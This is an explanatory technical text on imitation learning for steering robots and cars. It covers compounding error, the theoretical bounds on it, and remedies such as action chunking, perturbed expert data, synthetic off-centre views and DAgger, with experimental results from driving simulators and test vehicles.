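Later versions used learning again, but for a narrower task. In *Online Learning for Offroad Robots*, Hadsell, Sermanet and colleagues describe a classifier that judged whether ground was passable. Stereo vision could do this reliably only out to about 12 metres. The robot used the stereo results to label image patches of nearby ground, so no person had to label them. It trained the classifier on these patches as it drove, then applied it to patches 30 to 40 metres away.

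The classifier's judgements differed from the stereo labels 32.1 per cent of the time when Hadsell and colleagues fixed its weights in advance, and 15.1 per cent when it kept learning during the drive. The robot typically reached its goal two to four times faster than with the standard program. Since stereo could label only nearby ground, these rates are less informative about the classifier's accuracy on distant ground, where the robot needed it most. The labels could also be wrong, and in a talk on the work Hadsell and colleagues listed glare and tall grass among the causes.

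The classifier's output went into a map, and conventional software planned the route. *A Multi-Range Architecture for Collision-Free Off-Road Robot Navigation* (Sermanet, Hadsell and colleagues, 2009) describes the final version, in which the robot picked its next movement from a table of short manoeuvres recorded on earlier drives, some of them under human control. These recordings only supplied movements that the robot was physically able to make, whereas for DAVE the human had shown where to steer.

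Hadsell and colleagues say they moved away from the design of ALVINN and DAVE because learning from a driver takes a lot of human effort and because neither system built a map. Having a map mattered more in LAGR than it had for DAVE, since a LAGR robot had a destination and three attempts at each course, and so gained from remembering a dead end. DAVE's network reacted only to its current images, with no memory and no information about a destination. Neither reason shows how well a DAVE-style network would have done on the same ground if it only had to avoid obstacles.

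The modular design had its own problem, which was delay. As the team's vision software grew more complex, the robot began hitting more obstacles. Sermanet and colleagues tested the effect of delay in a picnic area by slowing only the control loop. With 360 milliseconds between taking an image and issuing a command, the robot usually avoided a barrel placed 3 metres from the start. At 510 and 660 milliseconds it usually hit the barrel, and at 960 it crashed repeatedly. To reduce the delay for nearby obstacles, the team ran a fast, simple stereo system for the nearest 5 metres alongside the slower long-range one.

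Another LAGR team did use the phrase "end-to-end learning". *Autonomous off-road navigation with end-to-end learning for the LAGR program* (Bajracharya, Howard and colleagues, 2009) uses it for a system with two learned terrain classifiers, one for nearby ground and one for distant ground, neither of which produced a steering command. Muller and Flepp returned to direct steering at NVIDIA in 2015, when they began work on DAVE-2, this time with a car that followed lanes on public roads.

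## Why do small steering errors grow into crashes?

### The geometry of drift

A small steering error moves a car off its path slowly at first and then faster. Take a car travelling along a straight road at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour), and suppose its network outputs a curvature of 0.0001 per metre instead of zero. That is a very gentle turn, part of a circle with a radius of 10 kilometres. In $t$ seconds the car covers $20t$ metres, so without any correction its sideways error in metres is

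$$y = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.0001 \times (20t)^2 = 0.02\,t^2$$

The error grows from 2 centimetres after one second to half a metre after five and about one metre after seven. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 85 centimetres to spare on each side.

The error grows with the square of time because wrong steering turns the car, and the turned car then moves sideways. Straightening the wheels doesn't undo the turn, so if the network made the same mistake for one second and then steered straight, the car would still point about 0.1 degrees off course and drift another 4 centimetres every second.

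The drift also grows with the square of speed. At 4 miles per hour, ALVINN's van would have needed more than a minute to drift a metre with the same curvature error. In *DriveMLP*, Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) train a policy by rewarding it for staying close to a recorded human drive, and for this reason they tolerate larger position errors at higher speeds.

Human drivers make errors of this size all the time but stay in their lane because they correct them. Pomerleau's pure pursuit rule shows how little correction is enough. If the car steers for a point in the middle of the lane 20 metres ahead and is 2 centimetres off-centre, the rule gives a curvature of $2 \times 0.02 / 20^2 = 0.0001$ back towards the centre. This exactly cancels the steering error, so the car settles 2 centimetres from the centre.

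### Off the expert's path

A cloned policy is trained on few examples of steering from an off-centre position. If it steers as if the car were centred, the car drifts as calculated above. The policy might also respond to the unfamiliar view by steering further from the centre.

Suppose the car steers away from the centre with a curvature of 0.0025 per metre for every metre of offset. If it starts 1 centimetre off-centre, its initial steering error is only 0.000025 per metre, a quarter of the constant error in the first example. But this error carries the car further from the centre, which makes the error larger. After 5.3 seconds the car is a metre off-centre, and the offset is multiplying by about 2.7 every second.

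*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a policy that learned to steer in a driving game by copying an expert, using simplified screen images as input. The policy failed three or four times a lap. Bagnell rejects the usual explanations for poor results in machine learning. The policy was a simple linear function, but that was adequate for the task. Its error on recorded examples held back from training was close to its training error, so it had not just memorised the data, and no amount of extra data stopped the failures. The failures almost disappeared when the policy was trained on the same number of examples from DAgger, a method that collects the expert's corrections while the policy drives. This is good evidence, at least for one game, that the problem was which situations the data covered.

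Canevaro and colleagues made a similar comparison with simulated cars, training the same network once by behaviour cloning and once on its own rollouts. In a simple motorway simulator, 48.7 per cent of the cloned policy's drives ended early, against 7.3 per cent for the policy trained on rollouts. Compounding error may not account for the whole gap. The two policies had different training signals, and both received the car's own speed and steering angle as inputs, which a cloned policy can misuse.

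### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on how much damage this feedback can do. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give it in this form:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

Here the horizon $T$ is the number of decisions in one drive. $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of a drive under the learned policy, and $J(\pi^*)$ is the expert's. Each decision costs between 0 and 1, for example 1 whenever the car is off the road and 0 otherwise. The error rate $\varepsilon$ is the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations in the expert's own drives. An open-loop test can measure $\varepsilon$, and the bound then gives an upper limit on the policy's expected cost in closed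 loop.

For an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, the proof is short:

1. Until its first mistake, the policy does exactly what the expert would do, so it meets the same situations as the expert.
2. The chance that the first mistake comes at a given step is therefore no greater than the policy's error rate at that step of the expert's drives. These rates average $\varepsilon$, so the chance of any mistake in $T$ steps is at most $T\varepsilon$.
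3. After the first mistake, assume the worst: every remaining decision costs 1. This adds at most $T$.
4. Multiplying the chance of a mistake by its greatest cost gives $T\varepsilon \times T = T^2\varepsilon$.

If mistakes did not affect later situations, their expected number would be $T\varepsilon$. The extra factor of $T$ comes from assuming in step 3 that the policy never recovers.

Ross and colleagues cite an example from 2006, by Kääriäinen, in which the growth really is quadratic. A program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. During training it always receives the correct previous item, and it errs with probability $\varepsilon$. In use it receives its own previous output. The expected number of mistakes over $T$ items can then reach

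$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

In a simple model, each item can take only two values, and after a slip the program continues from the wrong value until a second slip corrects it. The chance of being wrong at step $t$ is then $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-(1-2\varepsilon)^t)$, and summing this over all $T$ steps gives the same formula.

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 1{,}000$, the power $0.998^{1001}$ is about 0.135. The fraction is $0.865/0.004$, or about 216.3, and the total is $500 - 216.3 + 0.5$, which is about 284 mistakes. Without feedback the program would make one. The same calculation for other lengths gives:

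| Decisions, $T$ | Mistakes without feedback, $T\varepsilon$ | Kääriäinen's example | Ross and Bagnell's limit, $T^2\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 284 | 1,000 |

In the example, increasing the number of decisions from 10 to 100 multiplies the mistakes by almost 90. The growth then slows, because a program that flips between right and wrong can't be wrong much more than half the time.

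At ten decisions a second, 1,000 decisions take only 100 seconds. The limit of 1,000 wrong decisions is useless for a drive of that length because it allows every decision to be wrong. The limit is informative only when $T\varepsilon$ is well below 1.

Ross and Bagnell also found a case in which the learned policy's cost is exactly $(1-\varepsilon T)J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$. A policy would have this cost if it made all its mistakes at the first decision and never recovered. With probability $\varepsilon T$ it would leave the road at once and incur the full cost at every step, and otherwise it would drive like the expert. Its average error rate would be only $\varepsilon$, because it would be wrong at one decision in $T$.

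### When the car can recover

Most steering mistakes are not like that, and Ross and colleagues give a second bound that allows for recovery:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

The new quantity, $u$, is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can return the car to its lane in a few steps, $u$ is small and does not grow with the length of the drive. If one wrong action can cause a crash that ends the drive, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic again.

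In this bound, however, $\varepsilon$ is the policy's error rate in the situations that the policy itself reaches. Behaviour cloning does not directly measure or reduce that rate, so an expert's skill at recovering helps only if the policy has learned it too. DAgger's guarantee comes from reducing this error rate.

Being able to recover greatly reduces the number of mistakes. If Kääriäinen's program had a one-in-five chance of recovering at each step after a slip, it would make about 5 mistakes in 1,000 predictions instead of 284.

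Bagnell suggests treating $T$ as an *effective horizon*, the time over which a single mistake can affect the drive, instead of the actual number of decisions. On an open road with a policy that recentres the car, this might be a few seconds even on a journey of several hours. This also removes the bound's odd dependence on the camera's frame rate. When $T$ counts decisions, tripling the frame rate triples $T$ and raises the quadratic bound ninefold for the same $\varepsilon$, although the road and the car are the same.

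### Does a better loss remove the problem?

In 2024 Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra showed that the harmful dependence on the horizon is not inevitable. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, restate their result. The policy outputs a probability for each possible action, and training maximises the logarithm of the probability given to the expert's actions, added up over whole drives. Engineers call this the log loss. Suppose there are $n$ recorded drives, the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and the expert is one of a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate policies. Then, apart from a constant factor, the extra cost is at most

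$$T\,\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidates. Since the total cost of a drive can be anything up to $T$, the extra cost as a share of the maximum does not depend on the drive's length at all. Earlier analyses gave a cost in proportion to $T^2/n$.

This doesn't contradict Ross and Bagnell. Their proof starts from an error rate per decision, so it has to add up that rate over $T$ decisions in step 2. Foster, Block and Misra bound the chance of any mistake in a whole drive at about $\log|\Pi|/n$ and multiply by $T$ only once, to account for the harm that follows a mistake. Mistakes are no less harmful under their result, but with enough recorded drives, most new drives contain none.

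If the policy has a separate rule for every time step, $\log|\Pi|$ is itself proportional to $T$, and the quadratic growth returns. Large networks also make the bound very loose. DAVE's network had 71,886 adjustable numbers. At 32 bits each, $\log|\Pi|$ is about 1.6 million, so the bound is useless without well over a million recorded drives, and DAVE's team had about 1,500 clips. This way of counting is crude, since networks often learn from far less data than it implies, but it means that the theorem can't explain why a particular network drives well.

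The expert also has to be among the candidates. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) distinguishes the error caused by too few demonstrations from the error that remains when no candidate matches the expert. Neither a better algorithm nor more computation can remove the second kind. Bagnell considers the assumption of a perfect match generally far too strict. Such a match is certainly doubtful between a human driver, who remembers the last minute of the journey, and a network that receives one camera frame. Human drivers also vary, and for an expert whose actions are partly random, the bound shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

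### Steering is a continuous quantity

All these theorems count an action as either right or wrong. Steering is continuous, so a network will almost never match the expert's value exactly. If the expert steers with a curvature of 0.0200 and the policy with 0.0199, that counts as a mistake. The error rate $\varepsilon$ is then close to 1 even for an excellent policy, and the bound $T^2\varepsilon$ is useless.

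Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, measure the size of the difference instead and get a much more pessimistic result. They consider systems that are *stable*, meaning that the effect of any disturbance fades exponentially, both when nobody is steering and when the expert is. They construct a family of these systems in which the learned policy's error can still grow over $T$ steps at least in proportion to $1.05^T$, up to a ceiling. This is a factor of about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. The result applies to any method that learns only from the expert's recordings, provided the learned policy is smooth, uses only the current state, and has no randomness that varies with the state.

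The core of the proof uses a state with two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The expert keeps $x_1$ at zero, so the recordings show how it responds to $x_2$ but not how it would respond to a nonzero $x_1$. Two different physical systems fit these recordings equally well.

Once the learner copies the expert's response to $x_2$, each step multiplies any error in $x_1$ by $1.5 + a$ in one system and by $-0.875 + a$ in the other, where $a$ is the learner's response to $x_1$. Choosing $a = -1.5$ removes the error in one step in the first system but makes the multiplier $-2.375$ in the second. The best compromise, $a = -0.3125$, gives multipliers of $1.1875$ and $-1.1875$, so in both systems the error grows in size by about 19 per cent a step, or nearly a thousandfold in 40 steps.

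Simchowitz and colleagues produce the initial error in $x_1$ by adding a region where the expert's actions follow a complicated function that no finite set of recordings can determine exactly. When they simulated such a system, the loss on held-out recordings fell during training while the error in rollouts rose. Random actions did better than every learned policy, because the system was stable when left alone and the learned policies disturbed it.

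Dividing actions into bins, as ALVINN did with its 30 steering directions, makes exact matches possible again. But Simchowitz and colleagues point out that the rounding error can grow exponentially. Cao and Xie prove that it grows only polynomially if the system is stable and the probability of each binned action changes gradually with the state. It isn't enough for a small change in the state to cause a small change in the action. The results from 2024 and 2025 are therefore compatible, because the optimistic one covers actions that a learner can match exactly and the pessimistic one covers actions that it can only approximate.

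Simchowitz and colleagues show that in some systems that are unstable without steering, the error can grow as fast as $2^T$, whatever policy or training method the learner uses on the expert's recordings. They also show that if the recordings are spread widely enough around the expert's path, and the expert's steering stabilises the system, the error of ordinary behaviour cloning grows at most in proportion to $T$.

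### Looking less often

One remedy is *action chunking*, in which the policy predicts several actions from one observation and carries them out before it uses a new one. The policy ignores new information during that time, but if it responds wrongly to errors, responding less often gives it fewer chances to amplify them. If the system is stable, the errors also shrink in the meantime.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a policy predicts actions in long enough chunks, its error in a rollout is at most a constant times its error on the expert's recordings, however long the rollout. Fairly short chunks can be enough, but the policy has to carry them out in full. Predicting ten actions and using only the first gives no such guarantee. The system must also be stable without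 feedback. Chunking raised success rates on a difficult simulated robot-arm task, but was disastrous for a simulated running robot, which is unstable without constant correction.

Later experiments cast doubt on part of this explanation. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026), Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues compared chunking with a policy that chose a new action at every step but used an observation from several steps earlier. On 90 simulated tasks for a robot arm, the ordinary policy succeeded 68.9 per cent of the time, the chunked policy 89.2 per cent and the delayed policy 94.0 per cent. The delayed policy made as many decisions as the ordinary one, so making fewer decisions can't explain its success. Lazzati and colleagues argue that an older observation is safer because fewer errors had built up when it was recorded, so it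 looks more like the training data.

For systems that change smoothly, an ordinary policy's error can grow as $2^T$ over $T$ steps, while either chunking or a delay of $k$ steps limits the growth to about $(k+1)^{T/k}$. With $T = 100$ and $k = 10$, the limit is a factor of about $3 \times 10^{10}$ instead of $10^{30}$, though neither figure is a forecast.

Delay did not always work as well as chunking. When hanging up a tool, the ordinary policy succeeded 28.0 per cent of the time, the delayed policy 51.6 per cent and the chunked policy 75.2 per cent. Choosing the delay at random at each step raised the success rate to 71.8 per cent, which Lazzati and colleagues attribute to combining several different predictions. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) also finds that compounding error is only part of the reason for acting without fresh observations. It played a significant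 role only with the smallest training set, of 100 demonstrations.

### Is a car stable?

A car that takes steering commands is not stable in the sense that Zhang and colleagues require. If a disturbance turns it by a tenth of a degree, the error persists and the car drifts until something corrects it. Their guarantee for chunking therefore does not cover a network like DAVE-2 that outputs curvature. But a car with a constant steering error drifts off course in proportion to the square of time, not exponentially. At ordinary speeds, the drift grows exponentially only if the policy steers the wrong way.

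The pessimistic theorem for stable systems also depends on the learner not knowing how the system responds to its actions. Simchowitz and colleagues note that a learner with this knowledge could limit itself to policies that keep the system stable. Engineers know well how a car responds to steering, and Pomerleau's shifted images relied on this knowledge. An end-to-end network still has to learn from data how the car's position appears in an image, including in views that the recordings lack.

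A network may instead output a path for a controller to follow. For robot arms, Zhang and colleagues point out that such a controller makes the system stable by pulling the arm towards the commanded position, and a controller pulls a car towards its path in much the same way. But if each new path starts from the car's current position, the controller can't correct an error in the path itself. If the car is 30 centimetres off-centre and the network outputs a path parallel to the lane, even a perfect controller will keep it 30 centimetres off-centre.

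The kind of command still affects the worst case. Lazzati and colleagues calculate that when each command sets the position directly, an ordinary policy's error grows roughly as $T^2\varepsilon$ instead of exponentially, and that chunking or delay divides this by $k$. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) analyses how the growth of cloning errors also depends on the controller's gain, which sets how strongly the controller reacts to a deviation.

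Old observations are also more dangerous for a car than for a robot arm at a table. At 20 metres per second, a car that acts on an image half a second old has travelled 10 metres since the image was taken. The LAGR robot, moving much more slowly, usually hit a barrel when its control loop had a delay of about half a second. A chunk of actions long enough to limit drift may be too long for the car to react in time when a pedestrian steps into the road.

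### Disturbing the expert

The other remedy Zhang and colleagues analyse changes the training data. While the expert drives, a computer adds small random disturbances to the expert's actions, and the expert corrects for their effects. The recorded actions are the ones the expert intended, without the disturbances. The policy trains on an equal number of drives with and without disturbances.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the error in a rollout then grows at most in proportion to $T$, even if the system is unstable without steering. The proof requires that the expert can recover from disturbances and that both the system and the policies respond smoothly. The noise works because it enters through the steering, as the policy's own mistakes will. It therefore pushes the vehicle furthest in the directions where those mistakes would grow fastest, so the recordings contain the most corrections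 there. In simulations of running robots, this method did about as well as DAgger with only one round of data collection, but training on the disturbed actions instead of the intended ones was catastrophic.

The conditions fit lane keeping fairly well, because a competent driver recovers easily and steers more the further the car is off-centre. They fit less well where the car may hit a kerb, or near an obstacle, where a small change in position can change the right action from passing on the left to passing on the right.

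The method also avoids one of the problems Pomerleau saw in having the driver swerve. Because the computer causes the swerve, the network doesn't learn to leave the road. Swerving in traffic is still dangerous. At 20 metres per second, a disturbance of 0.001 per metre lasting one second moves the car 20 centimetres sideways and leaves it drifting at 40 centimetres per second. In the 3.5-metre lane from the first example, the driver would then have about a second and a half to respond before the car reached the line.

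## How can a network learn to recover from positions its teacher never reached?

Disturbing the expert's steering gives a network examples of recovery, but the car has to actually swerve. Another remedy is to generate the missing views in software and calculate the right steering for each, as Pomerleau did with ALVINN's shifted images. A third is to let the partly trained network drive and have an expert label the situations it gets into.

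### DAVE-2's three cameras

To train DAVE-2, Bojarski and colleagues mounted three cameras behind the windscreen. While a person drove down the lane, the left and right cameras recorded what the centre camera would have seen from two off-centre positions. Software warped the image from the nearest camera to simulate other positions and a car pointing in the wrong direction. The size of each shift or rotation was random, with a standard deviation twice what the team had measured in human drivers.

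The label for each changed image was the steering that would return the car to the right position and direction in two seconds. Bojarski and colleagues give no formula, but Pomerleau's pure pursuit rule gives a rough estimate. At 20 metres per second the car covers 40 metres in two seconds, so correcting an offset of half a metre takes a curvature of about $2 \times 0.5/40^2 = 0.0006$ per metre. At 10 metres per second the curvature is four times as large. DAVE-2 doesn't receive the car's speed, so for the same view it can only learn a compromise between the two curvatures or estimate the speed from the type of road.

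To warp an image correctly, software needs the distance to every object in it, which the team did not have. They assumed that everything below the horizon was flat ground and everything above it was infinitely far away. Suppose the camera is 1.2 metres above the road and the number plate of the car ahead is 0.6 metres above the road and 10 metres away. A line from the camera through the plate reaches the ground at 20 metres, so the software treats the plate as road at that distance and moves it only half as far as it should. The top of a lorry, above the horizon, doesn't move at all. Cars, poles, trees and buildings are therefore distorted, and the distortion grows with the size of the shift. Bojarski and colleagues say this was not a big problem for training. That is plausible for lane following, which depends mostly on the ground, but the distortion might matter more for a network that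 has to steer around other cars.

Most of the 72 hours of recorded driving came from New Jersey. The team trained only on stretches where the driver stayed in a lane, and included extra curves so the network would not favour going straight. The network had about 250,000 adjustable numbers, more than three times as many as DAVE's.

On a typical drive from NVIDIA's office in Holmdel to Atlantic Highlands, the car steered itself about 98 per cent of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another. It also drove 10 miles on the Garden State Parkway, a multi-lane highway, without the driver taking over. The whole system could therefore follow lanes on ordinary roads under supervision, but it is unclear how much the off-centre views contributed, because the team reported no road test of a network trained without them.

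### Perturbed paths and made-up collisions

*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes a driving network built at Waymo and trained on about 30 million examples, equal to 60 days of non-stop driving. The network took in drawings of the scene from above, produced by a separate perception system, instead of camera images. The drawings showed the road, the traffic lights, the route and a box for each road user. The network then output a path for a controller to follow.

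Plain imitation was still not enough. On a narrow street with a parked vehicle, for example, the network would get stuck or hit the vehicle when it could have edged past. This is evidence that neither a large dataset nor a clean picture of the scene removes the problem.

With drawings, there is no need to warp an image, because software can simply draw the car somewhere else. Bansal and colleagues made up new paths as follows:

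1. Take a recorded path and keep its start and end.
2. Move the midpoint by up to half a metre in each direction, and turn the car at that point by up to 60 degrees.
3. Fit a smooth path through the three points, and discard it if it bends too sharply to be practical.

The network learned from the part of the path that leads back to the lane, but its input also showed the car leaving the lane, as a series of recent positions. Bansal and colleagues gave these examples a tenth of the weight of real ones to keep the network from learning to drive erratically.

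Some of the made-up paths ran off the road or into other vehicles. Bansal and colleagues kept them, because the real recordings contained no collisions. Since copying such a path would teach the network to crash, they added terms to the loss that penalise bad outcomes directly. The one for collisions, at each future time step, is

$$L_{\text{collision}} = \frac{1}{WH}\sum_{x}\sum_{y} B(x,y)\,O(x,y)$$

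where the drawing is $W$ pixels wide and $H$ pixels high, $B(x,y)$ is the network's predicted probability that its own car will cover a pixel, and $O(x,y)$ is 1 if another road user covers it and 0 otherwise. The loss is large when the predicted car overlaps something else, whatever the human driver did.

The finished network drove a real car through turns and past stop signs and traffic lights. Bansal and colleagues expected that merging and other highly interactive manoeuvres might still need reinforcement learning with simulated traffic.

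### Rebuilding the recorded scene

A network that works from camera images needs a realistic image from each new position. In *RoaD*, Garcia-Cobo, Igl and colleagues (2025) used AlpaSim, an NVIDIA simulator. It uses 3D Gaussian splatting to turn a recorded drive into a three-dimensional scene made of many small, soft-edged blobs of colour, which it can render from places the car never went. Because each object in the scene has a depth, this method doesn't need the flat-ground assumption.

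The pictures get worse as the car moves away from the recorded path, so Garcia-Cobo and colleagues excluded anything that happened more than 4 metres from that path. Other road users repeat their recorded movements and don't react to the car. If the policy stops where the human kept going, a car behind may drive into it, and the team did not count such collisions against the policy.

A policy can also drive in such a scene, which makes it practical to train a camera-based network on its own mistakes without risking a real car.

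### Letting the learner drive

The standard method for training on the learner's own mistakes is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. In the version that Ross and colleagues tested most, it works like this:

1. The expert drives, and a first policy trains on the recorded pairs of observation and action.
2. The policy drives, and a computer records the situations it reaches.
3. The expert gives the right action for each of those situations.
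4. The new pairs join all the earlier ones.
5. A new policy trains on the whole collection, and the process returns to step 2.
6. After $N$ rounds, the developer keeps the policy that performs best in validation.

In step 2, the expert can also make some of the decisions, with a probability that falls each round. This helps because the first policies may make so many mistakes that they end up in situations a better policy would never reach.

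Ross and colleagues proved that if the number of rounds is roughly proportional to $uT$, one of the policies, $\hat\pi$, satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

As before, $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over right after it. $\varepsilon_N$ is the average error of the single policy that best fits the data from all $N$ rounds. $O(1)$ is an amount that does not grow with $T$.

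To see where $uT\varepsilon$ comes from, suppose the policy makes the first few decisions of a drive and the expert makes the rest. Handing over one decision later changes the cost only if the two disagree at that decision, and then adds at most $u$. If they disagree with average probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations the policy reaches, letting the policy make all $T$ decisions adds at most $uT\varepsilon$.

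The rest of the proof shows that at least one policy has a low error in the situations it reaches. Each round fits a policy to all the data so far, then tests it in the situations its own driving leads to. For suitable losses, the average error in these tests approaches $\varepsilon_N$ as the rounds continue, and at least one policy must do no worse than the average.

With $T = 1{,}000$, $\varepsilon_N = 0.001$ and $u = 5$, the extra cost is at most 5 plus the constant, compared with at most 1,000 for behaviour cloning with the same error rate. The advantage disappears if a single mistake can ruin the whole drive. The guarantee is also weak if no policy can match the expert, for example because the expert has information that the camera doesn't capture. The proof requires a bowl-shaped loss with one lowest point, which neural networks generally don't have. In this example, the guarantee would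 also require thousands of rounds, but in practice a few have often been enough.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, the racing game in which Bagnell described a cloned policy failing three or four times a lap. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. The policy steered five times a second from a 25-by-19-pixel image, and each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. The cloned policy didn't improve with more laps, because the expert's laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. With an earlier method, which chose at random between policies from different rounds, the kart still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. The test is good evidence about recovery, but it doesn't show how the policy would handle unfamiliar roads, because the kart drove at a fixed speed on a single track.

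In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state. The cloned player often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped from a distance and never showed how to get free. DAgger added examples of being stuck to the training data, and the player learned to escape. The player did slightly better when the expert made some of the decisions in the early rounds, covering an average distance of 3,030 out of about 4,250, instead of 2,980. Ross and colleagues suggest that this avoided filling the data with near-identical examples of a player stuck in one place.

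### Why people make poor labellers

DAgger needs the expert to say what to do while the learned policy is driving, and people find this difficult. Pan, Cheng and colleagues point out in *Learning Deep Neural Network Control Policies for Agile Off-Road Autonomous Driving* that human drivers rely on constant feedback. A driver turns the wheel a little, feels the car respond and adjusts. If the policy is in control and the human's wheel only records labels, the car doesn't respond to it, and the driver may turn the wheel much too far or stop correcting, which makes the labels biased and inconsistent.

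Labelling still images afterwards doesn't solve this, because a single frame doesn't show how fast the car is moving or whether it is sliding, and the right steering may depend on both. Pan and colleagues conclude that, with human labels, DAgger can perform as badly as plain cloning.

A computer program doesn't have this problem, because it calculates an action from the vehicle's position and speed, no matter who is driving. Pan and colleagues used such a program to teach AutoRally, an off-road car one metre long and weighing 22 kilograms. The expert was a *model-predictive controller*. At each step it used a model of the car to plan the next two seconds, favouring plans that kept the car near the middle of the track and close to 7.5 metres per second without sliding. Then it carried out the first action in the plan and planned again.

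The expert relied on satellite positioning and motion sensors that cost more than $6,000. The learner had a camera and wheel-speed sensors that cost less than $500, and had to choose steering and throttle 50 times a second. The team compared cloning with DAgger on an oval dirt track about 3 metres wide. During the three rounds of DAgger, the expert made 60, 36 and 21 per cent of the decisions. Each finished policy then attempted three one-minute drives:

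| Training | Examples | Average speed (m/s) | Share of the minute completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 3,000 | 4.97 | 100% |
| Cloning | 6,000 | 6.02 | 51% |
| Cloning | 9,000 | 5.79 | 53% |
| Cloning | 12,000 | 5.95 | 69% |
| DAgger, one round | 6,000 | 6.02 | 100% |
| DAgger, two rounds | 9,000 | 5.89 | 100% |
| DAgger, three rounds | 12,000 | 6.07 | 100% |

The expert averaged 6.05 metres per second. The first cloned policy finished only because it had learned the throttle badly and drove slowly. The faster cloned policies crashed. In one example, the vehicle hit a part of the boundary that the expert had rarely approached. The test was small, with three drives per policy on one track, but the result was consistent and came from a real vehicle on loose ground. DAgger worked even though the team stopped drives that were about to crash and left them out of the data.

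### Teachers that read the simulator

A simulator makes a computed expert much easier to build, because it holds the exact position of everything in the scene. A *privileged expert* reads these positions directly, while the learner sees only rendered images. *Learning by Cheating* (2019) described an early driving system of this kind. Its teacher was also a trained network, and it supervised a camera-based student in the situations the student reached.

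In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) used a privileged expert in the CARLA driving simulator to retrain SimLingo, a camera-based network that had learned from a fixed set of recordings. They first examined SimLingo's failures on Bench2Drive, a set of short test routes. They excluded five failures in which an emergency vehicle came from behind, outside the camera's view. Of the other 68, 53 were collisions. Near-collisions were much more common in these tests than in SimLingo's training data, so the network had little chance to learn how to avoid a crash at the last moment.

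The usual expert in such work is PDM-Lite, a program that completes 92 per cent of the Bench2Drive routes successfully. Zhong and colleagues found that it was less reliable as a teacher when a collision was close. They took 7,226 situations, each from the last 20 frames before a collision by the network, and calculated that the car would still have crashed in 45 per cent of them if it had followed PDM-Lite's plan from there. PDM-Lite follows a fixed route and responds to most dangers by braking, and by then the car often could not stop in time.

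They made two changes to the expert. The first let it shift its path sideways, or slow down in a junction instead of stopping there, which reduced the share of plans that led to a crash from 45 to 31 per cent. The second made it ignore any road user outside SimLingo's field of view, because the network can't learn to react to something it doesn't see. Ignoring those road users helps explain why the new expert, which succeeds on 82 per cent of routes, drives worse than PDM-Lite.

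The team then collected data in two runs. In the first, the network drove until it had a collision or broke a rule, and the expert took over to recover. The team also kept the moments before the failure, labelled with what the expert would have done. In the second, the expert took over earlier, usually when calculations showed that braking would no longer prevent a crash but another manoeuvre would. The network trained on about 51,000 new examples, mixed with some of the original data to preserve what it had already learned.

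| Test | Measure | SimLingo | After RoG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive | Routes completed successfully | 67.3% | 73.3% |
| Longest6 v2, with routes about ten times as long | Driving score out of 100 | 22 | 45 |
| Fail2Drive, with unfamiliar objects and situations | Routes completed successfully | 55.0% | 63.0% |

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the retrained network also used a newer vision-language model. When Zhong and colleagues held that model fixed on Bench2Drive, retraining raised the success rate by 6.5 percentage points with the old model and 8.1 with the new one. But more than a quarter of the short routes still ended in failure.

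Further tests suggest that the timing of takeovers matters more than the amount of data. Without the early takeovers, the success rate fell by 7.7 percentage points, and without the labelled moments before each failure it fell by 5.6. A rival set of takeover rules collected about three times as many examples, but its success rate was only 67.4 per cent. Swapping the new expert into that rival method didn't improve its driving score. The calculations assume that other road users don't react. The method also depends on the CARLA simulator, so these results don't show that it works with real images.

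### Using the policy's own drives as demonstrations

RoaD, a method from Garcia-Cobo and colleagues, runs the policy in scenes reconstructed from real recordings. It uses the path the human took in each recording instead of an expert that can answer queries. At each step, the policy proposes 64 paths, and the car follows the one closest to the human's. If even that path is more than 3 metres from the human's on average, software gradually bends it back. The policy then trains on the resulting drives as if they were demonstrations. These drives contain the policy's own small errors, followed by returns to sensible driving.

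RoaD adapts CAT-K, an earlier method for simulated traffic that takes the policy's most likely actions and picks the one closest to the human's. In a planning task, CAT-K reduced collisions by 25.7 per cent and off-road driving by 33.9 per cent, according to *Closed Loop Supervised Fine Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models* (2025). CAT-K has to calculate which action would return the car to the human's path, which is difficult for a network that outputs several seconds of driving at once.

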